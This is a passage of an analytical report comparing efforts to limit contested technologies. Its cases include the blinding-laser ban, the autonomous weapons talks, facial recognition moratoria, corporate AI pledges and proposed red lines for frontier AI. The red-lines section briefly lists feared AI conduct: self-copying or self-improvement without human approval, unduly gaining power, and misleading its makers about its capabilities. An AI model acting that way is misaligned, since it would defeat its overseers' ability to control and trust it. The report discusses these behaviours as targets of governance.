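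Human Rights Watch thinks the stigma of the ban on blinding lasers may have restrained even countries that never joined it. Crootof argues that states gave up little, since a dazzler, which impairs sight only temporarily, can often do the same job. Both may be right, since the ICRC's warning about mass production suggests that the ban did prevent some production, while dazzlers made the ban easier to obey.

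Another early ban did not last. In 1899 several governments renounced projectiles that spread asphyxiating gases. In the First World War, armies released gas from cylinders, which the wording did not cover, and also fired the banned gas shells.

### The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots

In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic called for a treaty against "fully autonomous weapons". IPS's *Rights Groups Call for Ban on Futuristic Killer Robots* (2012) reported that many experts expected such weapons in 20 to 30 years. It also reported that Human Rights Watch cited the laser protocol as proof that states could ban a weapon early. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in April 2013. Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch wrote in *Ethik und Militär* that the campaign had about 50 member groups in two dozen countries by 2014.

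The campaign wanted to ban the development, production and use of autonomous weapons, which went further than the laser protocol. Its members argued that a machine could not reliably distinguish a civilian from a fighter, or weigh the military value of an attack against the civilians it would kill. They also feared the weapons would spread. In July 2015, more than 3,000 artificial intelligence and robotics experts warned in an open letter that autonomous weapons would need no rare materials and could become the "Kalashnikovs of tomorrow".

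Better software might resolve the first of these objections, but some opponents would reject even a machine that made no mistakes. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, objects to an algorithm making life-and-death decisions at all. "That's not something that you can fix with better technology," she said in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).

The campaigners' demand has since become more flexible. By 2022, Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch was calling for a treaty to "prohibit & restrict" autonomous weapons, according to Common Dreams (2022). The coalition, now called Stop Killer Robots, still wants to prohibit systems that target people, but such a treaty could allow others under rules that keep a person in control.

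### What counts as autonomous

The campaigners' definition in 2015 covered weapons that select and engage targets "without meaningful human control". The word "meaningful" makes this definition hard to apply. Suppose an officer sends a drone to search a valley for tanks, and the drone finds one and destroys it. The officer chose the area and the type of target, but not which tank to attack. A government that wants to keep the drone can say a person was in control, while its critics can say nobody decided on that particular attack.

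Many armed forces already own weapons that raise the same problem, such as ship guns that fire at incoming missiles faster than a sailor could react. A definition of autonomous weapons narrow enough to exclude these guns might also miss the drone.

In September 2026, states agreed to describe what they were trying to regulate as weapon systems that can identify, select and attack a target without human intervention, according to WOZ's *Killerroboter* (2026). The Swiss newspaper calls this description very unspecific, though Reto Wollenmann, the Swiss foreign ministry's adviser on military AI, considered it a success. It does not settle how much a person must do for an attack to count as human-controlled.

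### Consensus in Geneva and votes in New York

States began discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in 2013. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. It has not produced a new protocol since 2003 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

The United Nations General Assembly decides by majority, and supporters of new rules win easily there. In December 2024 it passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with Belarus, North Korea and Russia opposed. On October 29, 2026, one of its committees voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call for negotiations on an "instrument" to start under the Geneva convention. The United States and Israel joined the three earlier opponents.

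These votes are not binding, and they overstate support for a treaty, because an "instrument" can be a set of voluntary guidelines. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. That is still a majority of the convention's members, but a much smaller majority than in the votes.

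The convention's members met for their five-yearly review conference from November 16 to 21, 2026. Stop Killer Robots wanted a treaty within a year, and Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed a similar timetable. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, had suggested a slower one.

| Proposal | Time for talks | Intended result |
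|---|---|---|
| Seven states | 25 days in 2027 | Draft protocol in 2027 |
| Schialer | 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 | Draft protocol by 2028 |
| United States | Five years | Voluntary guidelines |
| Adopted on November 21 | 2027 and 2028 | An instrument that may or may not be binding |

Russia objected to the rules of procedure on the first day, trying to stop observers such as the European Union from speaking. Delegates moved to closed informal meetings, so the public could not follow most of the bargaining. Russia also argued that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons.

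WOZ reports that Wollenmann showed other diplomats a compromise at a reception on the first evening. It would allow negotiations to begin and let states decide later whether the result would be legally binding. The conference adopted much the same arrangement after 4 a.m. on Saturday. A group of experts will draft the text by 2028 and recommend its legal form, but any member can still veto the result.

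The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called the outcome a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed to a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had hoped for a binding deal in 2026. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a separate appeal for governments to agree on limits for AI, had the same target year. An unnamed diplomat from a country that favors new laws told Reuters that the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse" (*States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028*, 2026). Unlike earlier rounds of talks, the two-year plan commits states to writing something.

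### Autonomous weapons in use

Accounts differ on how far these weapons have spread, partly because they define the weapons differently. Reuters reports growing alarm about the use of lethal autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. NPR calls the drones that kill civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza "semi-autonomous" and says people remain in control for now, though very remotely. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists say armed drones able to strike on their own have appeared in a few conflicts but armies have not adopted them widely.

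If the activists are right, a treaty in 2028 could still come before autonomous weapons are widely used, though not before their first use. The weapons arrived sooner than the 20 to 30 years forecast in 2012.

Military use of AI has spread faster in choosing targets for people to approve than in weapons that attack without human intervention. WOZ reports that the United States used AI to select about a thousand targets in the first 24 hours of its attack on Iran. One was a girls' school in Minab, where more than 168 people died, most of them children, according to the monitoring group Airwars. The US military has investigated the strike but not published its findings, so the public does not know whether the mistake came from the software or the people using it. A treaty on weapons that attack without human intervention might not cover such a system, even if the officer approving its suggestions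 has only seconds to check each one.

### Which weapons tolerate regulation

In *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, Watts (2015) tries to explain why some weapons bans succeed and others fail, drawing several criteria from the history of weapons law. States are more willing to regulate a weapon that is of little use to them, resembles weapons they already understand and has not yet reached their armies. They are also more willing if the weapon would not upset the military balance, causes injuries that doctors cannot treat well and disgusts the public.

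Crootof combined Watts's criteria with her own to get twelve conditions that favor a ban. She found that blinding lasers met many of them and autonomous weapons only one, an active civil society campaign. The most important differences are these:

| Condition that favors a ban | Blinding lasers | Autonomous weapons, as Crootof saw them in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Other weapons can do the job | Often, with dazzlers | Not where people would die or react too slowly |
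| States understand the effects | Yes | No, the weapons are new |
| Armies do not yet use it | Yes | No, some already do |
| It causes needless suffering | Probably | Not necessarily |
| The ban has a clear scope | Yes | No agreed definition |
| The public campaigns against it | Yes | Yes |

Crootof concluded that autonomous weapons had more in common with crossbows and submarines, which states had tried and failed to ban. She thought states might still regulate autonomous weapons even if they would not ban them, as they had with nuclear weapons, and favored a framework treaty with separate protocols on matters such as accountability.

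Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, reached a similar conclusion for a partly different reason. Watts saw traits of both tolerance and resistance to regulation in the weapons, but thought states were unlikely to accept a specific treaty soon, especially because they were uncertain how effective the weapons would be, whereas Crootof considered them uniquely effective. A government that is unsure what a weapon can do may refuse to renounce it in case it proves decisive.

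### The predictions and the campaigners' reply

Ten years later there is still no treaty, as Watts and Crootof both predicted. This is only limited support for the criteria, because they come from past cases whose results both already knew, and autonomous weapons are only one new case. The consensus rule could also explain the lack of a treaty, because it lets a few states block what nearly all the others want. But the laser protocol passed under the same rule in 1995, and the convention's procedure had not changed by 2026. The major military powers had much more to lose from a ban on autonomous weapons than from the laser ban, which supports Crootof.

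Some of her other points fit the record less well. She wrote in 2015 that states were already using autonomous weapons, but in 2026 even the campaigners said that wide use had not begun. She also saw agreeing on a description of the weapons as a major obstacle. States later agreed on one, though it is too loose to show which existing systems a ban would cover.

Two weeks before Crootof's article appeared, Human Rights Watch had acknowledged the main differences between blinding lasers and autonomous weapons in a memo. It accepted that the lasers would not have transformed warfare and that autonomous weapons might, and argued that this makes a ban more urgent. Crootof answers that urgency does not make states more willing to agree to one. She is right, because the feature that makes autonomous weapons dangerous to civilians also makes them valuable to the armies that would have to give them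 up.

The campaigners continued to argue from precedent. In December 2016 Human Rights Watch again argued that past disarmament treaties showed a ban to be achievable and effective. By 2020 the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic accepted that "no single source constitutes a model response", and instead proposed taking parts of a treaty from several existing laws and principles. This is a better argument, because negotiators can borrow a definition or a reporting duty from an older treaty even if the weapons have little in common, but it still gives the United States and Russia no new reason to sign.

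In 2022, Human Rights Watch proposed that willing states leave the consensus system and negotiate a treaty through the General Assembly, as they did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, or outside the UN altogether. After the November 2026 conference, Reuters reported that some observers and former military officials also wanted states to consider leaving the consensus system. Such a treaty would probably be stronger and quicker to write. But no country with nuclear weapons has joined the 2017 treaty, and a treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise bind mainly countries that do not make them. Its supporters would then have to rely on stigma, which may have worked for blinding lasers partly because few armies needed them.

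### Google's withdrawn pledge

Companies that supply AI to armed forces can set limits without a treaty. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used the company's AI to analyze drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract, and in June it published AI principles, promising not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It said it would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

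The pledge was broader than the treaty campaign because it applied to weapons in general, not only autonomous ones. But Google alone decided what counted as a weapon or an accepted norm, and it could change the text at any time. In February 2025 it removed both promises, less than seven years after making them. Its executives cited global competition in AI and argued that democracies should lead AI development and that companies and governments should work together on national security. They did not suggest that the original objections to AI weapons had weakened, but the market had changed, and rivals were already selling AI to the military.

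### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, faced the opposite pressure in early 2026, when the Defense Department demanded that it remove limits and allow the models to be used for any lawful purpose. Anthropic had a contract with the department worth up to $200 million, but it refused to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Department officials said they had no plans for either use, but that a supplier should not decide what the military may do.

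Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the demand on February 26. He accepted that autonomous weapons might one day be important for national defense, but objected that current AI models were not reliable enough to control them. Like Axon's promise about body cameras, this objection rests on a technical shortcoming and grows weaker as the technology improves, unlike Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance.

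The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that restricts military contractors from using its products in defense work. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department and said the agreement included limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation.

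The dispute shows that a company can lose business by keeping a limit, even one its customer says it has no plans to cross. It also shows how little one supplier's refusal can achieve alone, since the department had another supplier the same day. The effect of OpenAI's limits depends on the contract's wording and on who may interpret it. The laser protocol avoided the problem of refusing alone because it gave no signatory's army an advantage over another's.

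## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Governments have kept the ban on blinding lasers for 28 years, while New Orleans let its police use facial recognition again after 19 months. Most other limits fall between these two in durability or are too recent to judge. The table below uses Amazon to represent the four companies that limited sales to police, because it is the only one known to have cut off customers. The last six rows cover rules made after harm or wide use.

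| Case | Demand or trigger | Who was asked | Form of limit | Time to an answer | How long it held | Main evasion | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axon body cameras | April 2018, before a product existed | Company's ethics board | Promise | 14 months | 6½ years | Promise covered sales, not trials | One trial in Canada, no launch |
| Amazon, police use | May 2018, few users | Company | Moratorium | 2 years | 6½ years so far | Contract narrower than announcement | In force |
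| San Francisco police | 2019, police not using it | City legislature | Ordinance | Unclear | 7 years so far | Searches by other agencies | In force |
| California body cameras | 2019, before a product existed | State legislature | Moratorium by statute | Under a year | 3 years | None known | Expired January 2023 |
| New Orleans police | 2020, police already getting searches | City council | Ordinance | 1 month after exposure | 19 months for searches | Alerts from a private network | Searches legal for 39 crimes, live use banned |
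| EU, live recognition | November 2020, a few cameras running | EU legislators | Statute | 3½ years | 22 months so far | Searches after the event | In force |
| Meta glasses | March 2026, before launch | Company | None | No commitment | – | Unannounced code in the app | Neither launched nor renounced |
| Blinding lasers | 1989, before use | Governments | Treaty | 6 years | 28 years so far | None confirmed | In force |
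| Autonomous weapons | 2012, before use | Governments | None yet | No treaty after 14 years | – | – | Draft due by 2028 |
| Detroit police | Lawsuit, 2021 | City | Settlement | 3 years | 2½ years so far | None known | Enforceable until June 2028 |
| Rite Aid | Press exposure, 2020 | Regulator | Five-year order | 3½ years | 22 months, until the last store closed | None known | Stores closed |
| Facebook photo tags, Illinois | Lawsuit, 2015 | Company | Settlement | 6 years | Nearly 6 years so far | None known | Feature shut down |
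| Clearview, Illinois suit | Lawsuit, 2020 | Company | Settlement | 2 years | 4½ years so far | Police sales in other states | In force, partly until 2027 |
| San Diego plate readers | In use since 2023 | City council | Withdrawn permission | Unclear | Since November 2026 | Cameras of nearby towns | Removal due by February 2027 |
| EU, undressing tools | Scandal of late 2025 | EU legislators | Statute | About 6 months | Days | Sites stayed online | In force |

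### Scores on the six measures

The scores below run from 0 (worst) to 2 (best). For durability, a limit scores 2 if it still stands after at least five years, 1 if it lasted that long but has since ended or survives only in part, and 0 if it ended sooner. For displacement, a 2 means little of the activity moved elsewhere. A question mark means the evidence is too thin to score, and a dash means the measure does not apply.

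| Case | Demand met | Delay gained | Coverage | Compliance | Durability | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axon body cameras | 1 | ? | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Amazon, police use | 1 | ? | 0 | ? | 2 | ? |
| San Francisco police | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| California body cameras | 1 | 0 | 1 | ? | 0 | ? |
| New Orleans police | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| EU, live recognition | 1 | ? | 1 | ? | ? | ? |
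| Meta glasses | 0 | ? | – | – | – | – |
| Blinding lasers | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Autonomous weapons | 0 | ? | – | – | – | – |
| Detroit police | 1 | – | 1 | ? | ? | ? |
| Rite Aid | – | – | 0 | ? | ? | ? |
| Facebook photo tags, Illinois | 1 | – | 1 | ? | 2 | ? |
| Clearview, Illinois suit | 1 | – | 1 | ? | ? | ? |
| San Diego plate readers | 2 | – | 1 | ? | ? | ? |
| EU, undressing tools | 2 | – | 1 | ? | ? | ? |

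These scores are judgments, and adding them up would make little sense, because a limit that covers almost nothing does not make up for it by lasting a long time. Compliance is unknown in nine of the thirteen cases that produced a limit. San Francisco and New Orleans may score worse than other places partly because breaches there became public.

Delay is nearly as hard to score. California's moratorium gets a 0 because no launch followed when it lapsed. The ban on blinding lasers gets a 1 because the Red Cross had expected mass production, although Crootof doubts that armies gave up much.

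### Five explanations of success

Narrowness seems to help a ban pass more than it helps the ban work. A narrow and visible capability should be easier to ban, because everyone can tell what the ban covers and who is breaking it. The contrast between blinding lasers and autonomous weapons, which still have no agreed definition, supports this. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) raises the same difficulty about the EU's proposed ban on "manipulative" AI, since regulators would struggle to say which systems count. But undressing sites advertise exactly what they do, and most stayed online when the EU ban began. New Orleans named live face recognition in its ban, and officers still received alerts for two years. A narrow definition can also help people get around a limit. Hungarian police, for instance, could avoid the ban on live searches by waiting until a march was over.

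The main benefit of having few suppliers is that one company's promise covers more of the market. In 2019 Axon counted 48 of the 79 major city police agencies in North America as customers, according to WJCT's *Major Police Body Camera Manufacturer Rejects Facial Recognition Software*, so its promise reached much of the market. Amazon's promise reached little of it but has lasted at least as long. A dominant supplier can also end a limit alone, as Axon did once it found a willing police force. The ban on blinding lasers held even though several governments had laser programs, so a limit does not need a dominant supplier to last.

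Low revenue is an explanation that fits more of the cases. Axon had no product to withdraw, San Francisco's police were not using face recognition, and armies had not put blinding lasers into service. The main counterexample is Facebook, which gave up a feature that had run for a decade, though by then lawsuits had made it expensive. Meta's glasses are also a counterexample, because Meta was earning nothing from Name Tag but still would not renounce it. *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code* (Ars Technica, 2026) reports that a spokesman called Name Tag purely exploratory. Expected gains therefore seem to matter more to companies and armies than current earnings. That would also explain why military powers refuse to give up autonomous weapons whose value is still uncertain.

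In these cases, laws often did not outlast companies' promises. Virginia replaced its ban after a year, and Axon's promise lasted more than twice as long as California's moratorium. Google kept its pledge on AI weapons for almost seven years. Legislators face voters who are worried about crime, whereas a company with no product to sell has little reason to revisit its promise. The advantages of a law are that it binds every supplier within its reach and that legislators usually have to vote in public to end it. Amazon, by contrast, could narrow its moratorium in contract terms that few people read.

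An objection based on errors should weaken as the software improves. Axon's promise and, in part, California's moratorium fit this pattern. The ban on blinding lasers and San Francisco's ban on police use of facial recognition rest on other grounds, and both still stand. But opponents of autonomous weapons and of Meta's glasses would also object even if the systems worked perfectly, and they have not won a lasting limit. In New Orleans, campaigners who objected even to accurate software lost the vote when killings rose. Amazon's moratorium doesn't fit the pattern either. It followed a campaign based largely on error rates, yet it has survived years of improvement in the software. Amazon never made accuracy the condition for lifting it. Whether a limit lasts may therefore depend more on the condition written into it than on the argument that won it.

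Low expected value fits more cases than any of the other four explanations. But the blinding laser ban met most of the conditions at once, so its success cannot show which one mattered.

### Cloning, gene editing and other moratoria

Research on other technologies supports parts of this pattern. In *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, Herzog and Parson (2016) compared twelve moratoria on activities ranging from whaling to virus research. They distinguish pauses to study a risk from pauses sought by opponents who think the activity is wrong in itself. Scientists and companies sometimes support the first kind, but Herzog and Parson expect them never to support the second. This fits Axon, which rejected a categorical ban but accepted a delay because of concerns about reliability. Google's weapons pledge is a partial exception, though the company adopted it under pressure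 from its own staff.

The debate over human cloning followed a similar course. In 1997, after Scottish scientists cloned Dolly the sheep, a US federal commission called cloning a child morally unacceptable. But its members could not agree on the ethics, so they based their recommendation mainly on health risks to the child. Herzog and Parson suspected that the calm that followed was unstable, because research might reduce those risks. The biotechnology industry had quickly accepted a voluntary moratorium while warning President Clinton against hasty laws, much as Axon later presented corporate restraint as an alternative to slow legislation. Bills to ban cloning repeatedly failed in Congress. One from 2009 had 62 cosponsors but never reached a vote in the House, according to The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*.

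Cloning also shows how hard it is to define a capability. Some laws named one laboratory technique, and scientists developed others that the laws didn't cover. But a 1998 bill was so broad that drug companies and medical groups feared it would stop valuable research on human cells, and they helped defeat it. Herzog and Parson see this as a general dilemma, since a broad moratorium blocks useful work and a narrow one becomes merely symbolic.

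The account of genetically modified crops supports the explanation about accuracy, because favorable test results did little to end a ban when the objection did not depend on tests. In 1999 twelve EU member states, enough to block approvals, announced that they would suspend new ones until stricter rules were in place. The EU approved no crop under its new procedures until 2004. Its food safety authority consistently found the crops safe, but nine countries continued to block cultivation, partly because opponents distrusted agribusiness and the experts.

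Gene editing is another case in which a law was not enough. China already prohibited the creation of gene-edited babies when the scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had made them, but the ban lacked clear penalties. His university dismissed him, according to BioCentury. The violation also led to a stricter ban. Scientific American reports that China added penalties only afterwards, including fines of up to $15,000 and a five-year ban on research.

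Displacement happens in science too. The United States has restricted federal money for research on human embryos for decades, but state and private funding continued. Herzog and Parson write that some researchers had to choose between abandoning promising work, moving somewhere with fewer restrictions and working in a legal gray area.

Bans are especially hard to keep when the technology is very profitable. Britain once banned the export of industrial machines and blueprints and the emigration of skilled workers. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) describes how smugglers defeated these bans from the 1780s until the 1840s, when Britain repealed them as futile. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, concludes in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that countries and companies found it easier to hold back when a technology would take long to build and earn nothing along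 the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it.

### Early and late action compared

Which approach is faster depends on whether time is counted from a product's first use or from the lawsuit. Most remedies after harm came three to eleven years after first use. But Clearview settled two years after it was sued and Detroit three, about as long as Amazon and the EU took to answer early demands. The fastest answers came within weeks of a shock, Amazon's after George Floyd's death and Britain's after the Grok scandal. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that a transformative technology can itself create a brief opportunity for ambitious rules, though most proposals still fail. In these cases a death or a scandal created the opportunity, and campaigners or legislators who had a text ready could use it.

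Rules written after harm are usually more precise. Detroit based its lineup rule on case files, whereas San Francisco, acting early, accidentally banned its employees' phones. But hindsight does not guarantee good drafting, as the dispute over Minnesota's law on undressing tools shows. Early laws can also cover later products, as the Illinois law of 2008 did with photo tags. Rules written after harm also tend to miss harms that leave no record, such as people staying home from a protest.

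An early ban is easy to lift if it proves mistaken, whereas a late one requires people to remove equipment and find other ways to work, as in San Diego. Still, people sometimes give up established tools, as they did in Detroit and at Facebook.

Who a limit covers depends less on its timing than on its form. A settlement or a company's promise binds only the company that makes it. The EU has used the same statute to ban live recognition early and undressing tools late.

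The evidence on durability is weaker, because most late rules are recent and several have end dates. Herzog and Parson give a reason to expect late bans to last longer. They argue that in disputes over principle, a moratorium on a new activity disrupts few interests but may be less stable, because both the activity and the objections to it are still changing. They also say that stopping a long-standing practice is harder, but that it changes what people consider normal and can break up the interests that defended the practice. San Diego is a counterexample, since it ended its streetlight camera program and later authorized a new one.

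### How early and late action help each other

Campaigners who make early demands usually point to harm that has already happened elsewhere. The letter to Axon's board cited bias in other companies' software, the letter to Meta cited the two Harvard students, and the Red Cross used photographs of gas victims. A demand can therefore be early for one product but late for the wider technology. This makes Collingridge's dilemma less severe, because legislators can learn from a similar product before the new one spreads.

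Enforcement after harm can also strengthen the promises companies make before a launch. Facebook shut down its photo tags voluntarily, but only after the Illinois settlement. The threat of more suits under the same law gives Meta a reason to be cautious with its glasses that a coalition letter could not. Campaigners already try to involve after-harm regulators before a launch, as EPIC did when it appealed to the Federal Trade Commission over Name Tag. The commission might also be able to treat a broken public promise as deceptive, but none of these cases has tested that.

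Failed early demands can supply the text for later rules. New Orleans removed reporting duties from its 2020 ordinance, then adopted some in 2022 when it allowed face searches again. Virus research followed the reverse order. Influenza scientists voluntarily paused risky experiments in 2012 and resumed them a year later. After safety lapses at federal laboratories in 2014, the US government stopped funding a wider range of such work. Herzog and Parson think the first pause failed to reassure the public because the scientists used it to explain themselves rather than to listen.

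### The missing cases

Letters that companies ignore leave little evidence to study, so a collection of well-known campaigns probably overstates how often campaigns succeed. Products that companies quietly drop leave even less evidence, which makes restraint look rarer than it is. Meta decided against face recognition in its first Ray-Ban glasses in 2021, but the public learned of this only from a news report in 2026. These biases have opposite effects, and nobody knows which is larger.

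Maas argues that people remember dangerous weapons and failed arms control but forget the technologies that governments abandoned, including most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs that countries undertook or considered. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay or restraint, many of which still need checking. The reasons for restraint are often uncertain. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers seeing gasoline cars as more masculine and better for touring, but weak batteries may have mattered more. A longer list of cases will not help much if it mixes deliberate restraint with products that would have failed anyway.

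Twelve of the fifteen cases in the tables concern face recognition or other surveillance, and they are not independent. The ACLU and EFF campaigned in many of the American ones, and the protests of 2020 helped bring about both Amazon's moratorium and several city bans, so a single event may be counted as several successes. If researchers listed coalitions' demands before the outcomes were known, they could at least count the failures.

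## Red lines for frontier AI: demands, answers and enforceability

Campaigners began asking in 2024 for red lines on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Most of these demands are still unanswered, so their wording can be recorded now and compared later with what governments and companies do. They are also harder to meet than the earlier demands, because a model may acquire a dangerous capability in training whether or not its developer meant to sell that capability.

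### From Beijing to Congress

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists proposed five red lines at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing. They said no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, or unduly increase its own power. It also should not help people make weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or mislead its makers about whether it could do any of these things. The scientists did not propose tests for detecting these behaviors.

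The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* followed on September 22, 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people signed at first, and over 300 have now done so, along with more than 90 organizations. They want governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines with "robust enforcement mechanisms". The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, which run the campaign, give ten examples, including bans on AI control of nuclear launches and on AI-made child abuse images, but they endorse no particular red line and leave the choice to scientists and diplomats.

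That openness made the call easier to sign, but it gives a government nothing definite to accept or refuse. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton, so the campaign is less independent of the companies it wants to bind than the coalitions that wrote to Axon and Meta were.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published the Statement on Superintelligence, which concerns AI that would outperform people at nearly all mental work. Its signatories called for a ban on developing such AI until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. They did not say who would decide whether these conditions had been met.

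Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* on September 3, 2026. The bill is a full capability red line because it would ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers systems capable of planning and carrying out "the disempowerment of humanity". The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written rules. Individuals who broke the ban could face 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

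The bill has not become law. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the bill's support in Congress was unclear because the sponsors had not yet released the full text. In November, according to *Reason* magazine, Casar called a narrower ban a priority for the next Congress. It would cover recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. No text of that proposal appears to be public.

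| Demand | What it would forbid | For how long | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement, March 2024 | Five behaviors, including self-improvement without human approval | No end date | How to test for them |
| Global Call, September 2025 | Whatever governments agree on | No end date | The red lines themselves |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | Who decides that both conditions hold |
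| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Developing or deploying superintelligence | Permanently, with a temporary pause on other advanced AI | How broad a "broad range" of tasks is |
| Casar's narrower proposal, November 2026 | Recursive self-improvement | Not known | How much help from AI counts |

### Governments and the end-of-2026 deadline

The Global Call's organizers suggested that governments could endorse initial red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026 and refine them at a UN dialogue in Geneva in July. By the end of the year, the General Assembly could invite negotiations on an agreement, or a group of willing states could start them. This plan was more modest than the call itself, which asked for a finished agreement by the end of 2026.

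With less than four weeks left, no such agreement appears to exist. The organizers say they have been in contact with diplomats from over twenty countries and held six workshops in five countries within six months. They say participants in every workshop named the same six dangers, including cyberattacks, loss of control and help with making weapons of mass destruction. They report holding one of these workshops in connection with the summit in India, but list no red line that governments endorsed there. In November, the talks on autonomous weapons also missed their 2026 target.

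A few narrower agreements exist. In 2024 the presidents of the United States and China agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither country gave up anything it is known to have wanted, and neither can inspect the other's command systems. In 2021 all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation against using AI for mass surveillance. Britain was one of them, but its police have since expanded their use of live face recognition, which critics call mass surveillance. Countries can all support a red line this vague without changing their plans.

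National laws mostly rely on rules that companies write themselves. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that company safety policies have served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but a developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change. Such a law makes a company's promise public and enforceable while it lasts, but lets the company replace it with a weaker one.

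### The companies' promises and their revisions

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless reduced, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. According to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, 20 organizations have signed the commitments. Each sets its own thresholds and decides whether it has reached them.

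Anthropic had published a policy of this kind in September 2023. It set capability thresholds at which a model would require extra safeguards, and committed the company to pause development if those safeguards were not ready in time. In March 2025 Anthropic split its threshold for AI research into two levels. A model would reach the lower level if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher if it could dramatically speed up AI progress.

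Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause on February 24, 2026. Semafor reports that one executive saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead". The company also blamed a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. OpenAI had already said in April 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

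Some companies still have written promises to stop development. OpenAI's policy says that if a model reaches the critical level of ability in cyberattacks, the company will "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. Meta has said it would "stop development" in comparable circumstances. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office says that none of the companies has taken meaningful steps to back up such words. That is a political opponent's judgment, and a company that has never reached its own threshold has had no reason to stop, although the companies also decide when they have reached it.

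Axon's conditional promise about body cameras became easier to abandon as face recognition improved. A capability threshold works the other way, because it requires nothing until the technology becomes powerful. The promise is therefore easy to make, but the company has to keep it when it would lose the most by stopping. Anthropic's commitment to pause lasted 29 months. The company dropped it less than nine months before announcing that it had met a threshold the policy was written to cover. The old policy would not necessarily have forced a pause in November, since it required one only if safeguards were inadequate, but the company no longer had to determine whether they were adequate before continuing.

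### What a ban on self-improvement would forbid

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor "fully autonomously". Anthropic has not reached that point, but AI already does a growing share of its development work, and its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. A red line therefore has to specify how much of this work AI may do, from correcting a programmer's typing to replacing programmers entirely.

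The Beijing scientists and the Global Call's organizers based their red lines on human approval. An inspector could check for this by asking for a record of who authorized each training run, but the requirement is easy to satisfy. Suppose an AI system proposes a new training method, writes the code, runs the experiments and summarizes the results. A manager who reads the summary and approves the next model has given explicit authorization without necessarily understanding what the system did. A developer could therefore automate nearly all of its research without crossing the line.

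Anthropic's current policy, which took effect in July 2026, uses other tests. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways the threshold can be met. The first is if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is if Anthropic observes or expects one year of progress to match two years at the earlier pace. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of this doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

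| Where the line falls | What an inspector would check | Anthropic's position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
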